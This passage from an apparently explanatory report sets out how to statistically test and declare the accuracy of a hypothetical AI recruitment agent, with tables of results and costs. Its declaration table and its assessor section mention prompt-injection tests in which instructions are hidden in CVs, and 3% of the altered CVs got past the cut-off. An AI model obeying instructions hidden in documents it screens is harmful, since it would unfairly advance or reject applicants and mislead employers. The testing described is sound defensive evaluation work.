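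There are two problems with using the 294 effective runs from Step 3, which would give a bound of about 1%. First, an effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance, so Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting it into an exact interval. Second, the correlation of 0.6 comes from ordinary failures, and the provider has no severe ones from which to estimate a separate value.

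The bound on an error rate also depends on how many tasks give the agent a chance to make that error. Suppose only 80 of the 200 test applicants clearly meet every requirement. The agent can reject a clearly qualified person only in those 80 tasks, so the bound for that error is 3.7% of qualified applicants. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, similarly calls for exposure counts to support any safety claim about rare events.

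The provider would need about 30,000 distinct tasks without a severe error to bring the bound down to 0.01%, or five cases in 50,000 applications. Blocking the errors outside the model is more practical. If the agent can open only one applicant's record in each run, it has no other applicant's data to disclose. The software can also block the rejection of anyone whose recorded facts meet every written requirement, and send the application to a recruiter instead. This rule fails when the agent has recorded the facts wrongly, so the provider still has to measure how often that happens.

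### Step 5: The declaration

The instructions for use could contain the following declaration.

| Item | Declared information |
|---|---|
| System | Recruitment agent 2.1 with Model M, fixed version of 3 November 2026, and instruction set 14 |
| Tools | Applicant database (one record per run), calendar, email drafts |
| Conditions | Office jobs; CVs in English or German; a recruiter approves every rejection |
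| Test | 200 applications for 200 vacancies, none used in development; five runs each; database restored before every run |
| Accuracy | 900 of 1,000 runs fully correct: 90%, with a 95% interval of 86.6–93.4% that allows for repeated runs |
| Consistency | All five runs correct on 163 of 200 tasks (81.5%) |
| Severe errors | None seen on 200 tasks; the test does not rule out a rate of up to 1.5% |
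| Clearly qualified applicants rejected | None seen among 80; the test does not rule out a rate of up to 3.7% |
| Applicants with foreign qualifications | 168 of 200 runs correct on 40 tasks: 84%, with a 95% interval of 75–93% |
| Reworded CVs | 86% correct, or 0.96 of normal accuracy |
| Failing tools (one call in five) | 88% correct, or 0.98 of normal accuracy |
| Hidden instructions in CVs | 12 of 400 altered CVs (3%) passed the cut-off when the original did not; one attempt each, by testers who knew the defences |
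| Exclusions | Other languages, handwritten CVs, internal promotions, video interviews, and use without a recruiter's approval |

The counts matter as much as the percentages. Kaur describes a safety result for Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but the figure of four is the number of prompts with at least one harmful response. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. The recruitment provider avoids this problem by reporting both the number of runs and the number of tasks.

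The agent scores 7.5 percentage points lower on applicants with foreign qualifications than on the others (84% against 91.5%). With only 40 tasks in the group, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also be real and larger than measured. The provider would need about 300 tasks for this group to get a margin of error close to that of the overall figure. It should run them before release, since the errors could keep people from getting jobs.

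### Step 6: The assessor's check

The first assessor may be one of the provider's own staff, and an authority or a careful buyer may repeat the check later.

The assessor first reruns 40 randomly chosen tasks five times each and compares the results with the provider's on the same 40. Because the tasks are identical, the two scores should differ only through variation between runs, so a gap of more than about four points suggests that the agent or the test has changed. Other questions may need a larger sample. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) examined how much of a benchmark testers must run to reach the same conclusion about which of two agents is better. They needed 25% of the tasks for τ-bench but 90% for SWE-bench Verified. Huang also requires the sample to cover every group of tasks, so the assessor should include tasks in both languages and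 tasks involving applicants with foreign qualifications.

Next, the assessor runs the agent on about 50 applications that the provider has never seen. Outside recruiters could write them, as outside experts can contribute tasks to NIST's hidden-data programme, according to PYMNTS. With 50 tasks, chance alone could explain a score as low as about 82%. A lower score would suggest that the provider's own tasks were too easy or that the provider had adjusted the agent to them.

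The assessor then varies the conditions by changing names, reordering the sections of a CV, disconnecting the calendar during a booking, and hiding new instructions in the text. The assessor should also check whether the provider's graders catch errors. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would be a version of the agent with a deliberate fault, such as sometimes copying another applicant's data. If the graders notice only half of the planted errors, the clean record on 200 tasks supports an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, rather than 1.5%.

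An assessor should refuse to accept:

- a severe error rate of "0%" without the number of trials, the way the provider chose them and the definition of an error, which *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers necessary for interpreting such a figure
- a margin of error that treats repeated runs as independent
- test results for the language model alone, or for the same model in another scaffold
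- a success rate that leaves out crashed runs or empty replies
- a minimum score that the provider chose after seeing the results
- test tasks that the developers used to improve the agent

The provider should repeat the full test when it changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the interview cut-off, adds a language or type of job, or gives the agent a memory. Some of these changes may not legally count as substantial modifications, but each could make the declared figures wrong. A spelling correction in an email template needs only a check of the emails.

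### Where the file rests on judgement

The provider set its minimum success rate at 85% before testing, and the lower end of the interval, 86.6%, is above it. At 90% success, about 5,000 of an employer's 50,000 applications a year would still involve some error. The provider considers this acceptable because most failures in the test were recoverable, such as a wrong date or a badly timed interview, though an applicant who lost an interview through an unrecoverable failure might disagree. With a minimum of 87%, the agent would have failed under the correct interval but passed under the one that treats all runs as independent, whose lower end is 88.1%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the question of how to include uncertainty in such a minimum. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed the minimum is cautious and rewards providers that test more.

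The human comparison is subjective too. On the same 200 tasks, the average recruiter is right 88% of the time and the best one 94%. The agent is slightly better than the average recruiter and clearly worse than the best, and the file does not specify which of them the agent would replace. Recruiters who think like the three panel members do better, because the panel set the acceptable scores. The provider should therefore publish how often the panel members agreed.

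The choice of test tasks may matter most. Past applications provide realistic CVs, but mainly from the kind of people who applied to the provider's existing customers. Invented applications can cover rarer cases, but their mix reflects the provider's guesses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that a test set can have the right proportions for gender and ethnicity separately and still include too few people from a particular combination of groups. Kaur argues more broadly that a clean result sets no limit on errors in real use unless someone can justify the link between the test cases and the real ones. The bounds in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of multi-step agents, likewise depend on assumptions that audits do not test. The file should therefore explain where the 200 applications came from and which applicants they might not represent.

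### What the testing costs

Calculating the statistics takes almost no work. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates suitable intervals from a table of results and takes less than five minutes to install. Running the agent is not very expensive either. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for their 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 per run. Those were programming tasks, so a recruitment run may well use fewer.

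The hypothetical provider needs about 4,400 runs: 1,000 under normal conditions, 1,000 with reworded CVs, 1,000 with failing tools, 800 for hidden instructions, 200 for pairs of names and 400 for rankings. The table uses assumed prices of €3 per million tokens and €60 per hour of staff time.

| Cost item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and grading 200 tasks | 3 hours each | €36,000 |
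| Running the agent | 4,400 runs of 426,000 tokens | €5,600 |
| Reading 200 trajectories | 15 minutes each | €3,000 |
| Total | | €44,600 |

The total doesn't depend on how many employers buy the agent. A small provider with ten customers pays €4,460 per customer, while a large one with 1,000 pays about €45. The small provider pays more per customer again each time the model changes. If the provider can reuse its tasks, each full retest costs about €8,600, so retesting after four model changes a year would cost €34,400.

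The small provider can save €18,000 by testing the agent on only 100 tasks, as long as it declares the wider margin. At the same success rate and correlation, the margin would be 4.8 points, so the lower end of the interval would be 85.2%, just above the minimum. But the bound on severe errors would double to 3%. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar compromise, testing agents on samples from several benchmarks because running the full benchmarks would be prohibitively expensive.

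Small providers could also share the work of writing test tasks, for example through a trade association that keeps a hidden set and tests each member's agent. Every member would still have to add tasks for its own tools and types of job.

A company's size helps much less with severe errors. At €180 per task, the 30,000 tasks needed to bound the rate of severe errors at 0.01% would cost €5.4 million, which even a large provider is unlikely to spend on one version of one agent. Either company could restrict each run to one applicant's record with little programming.
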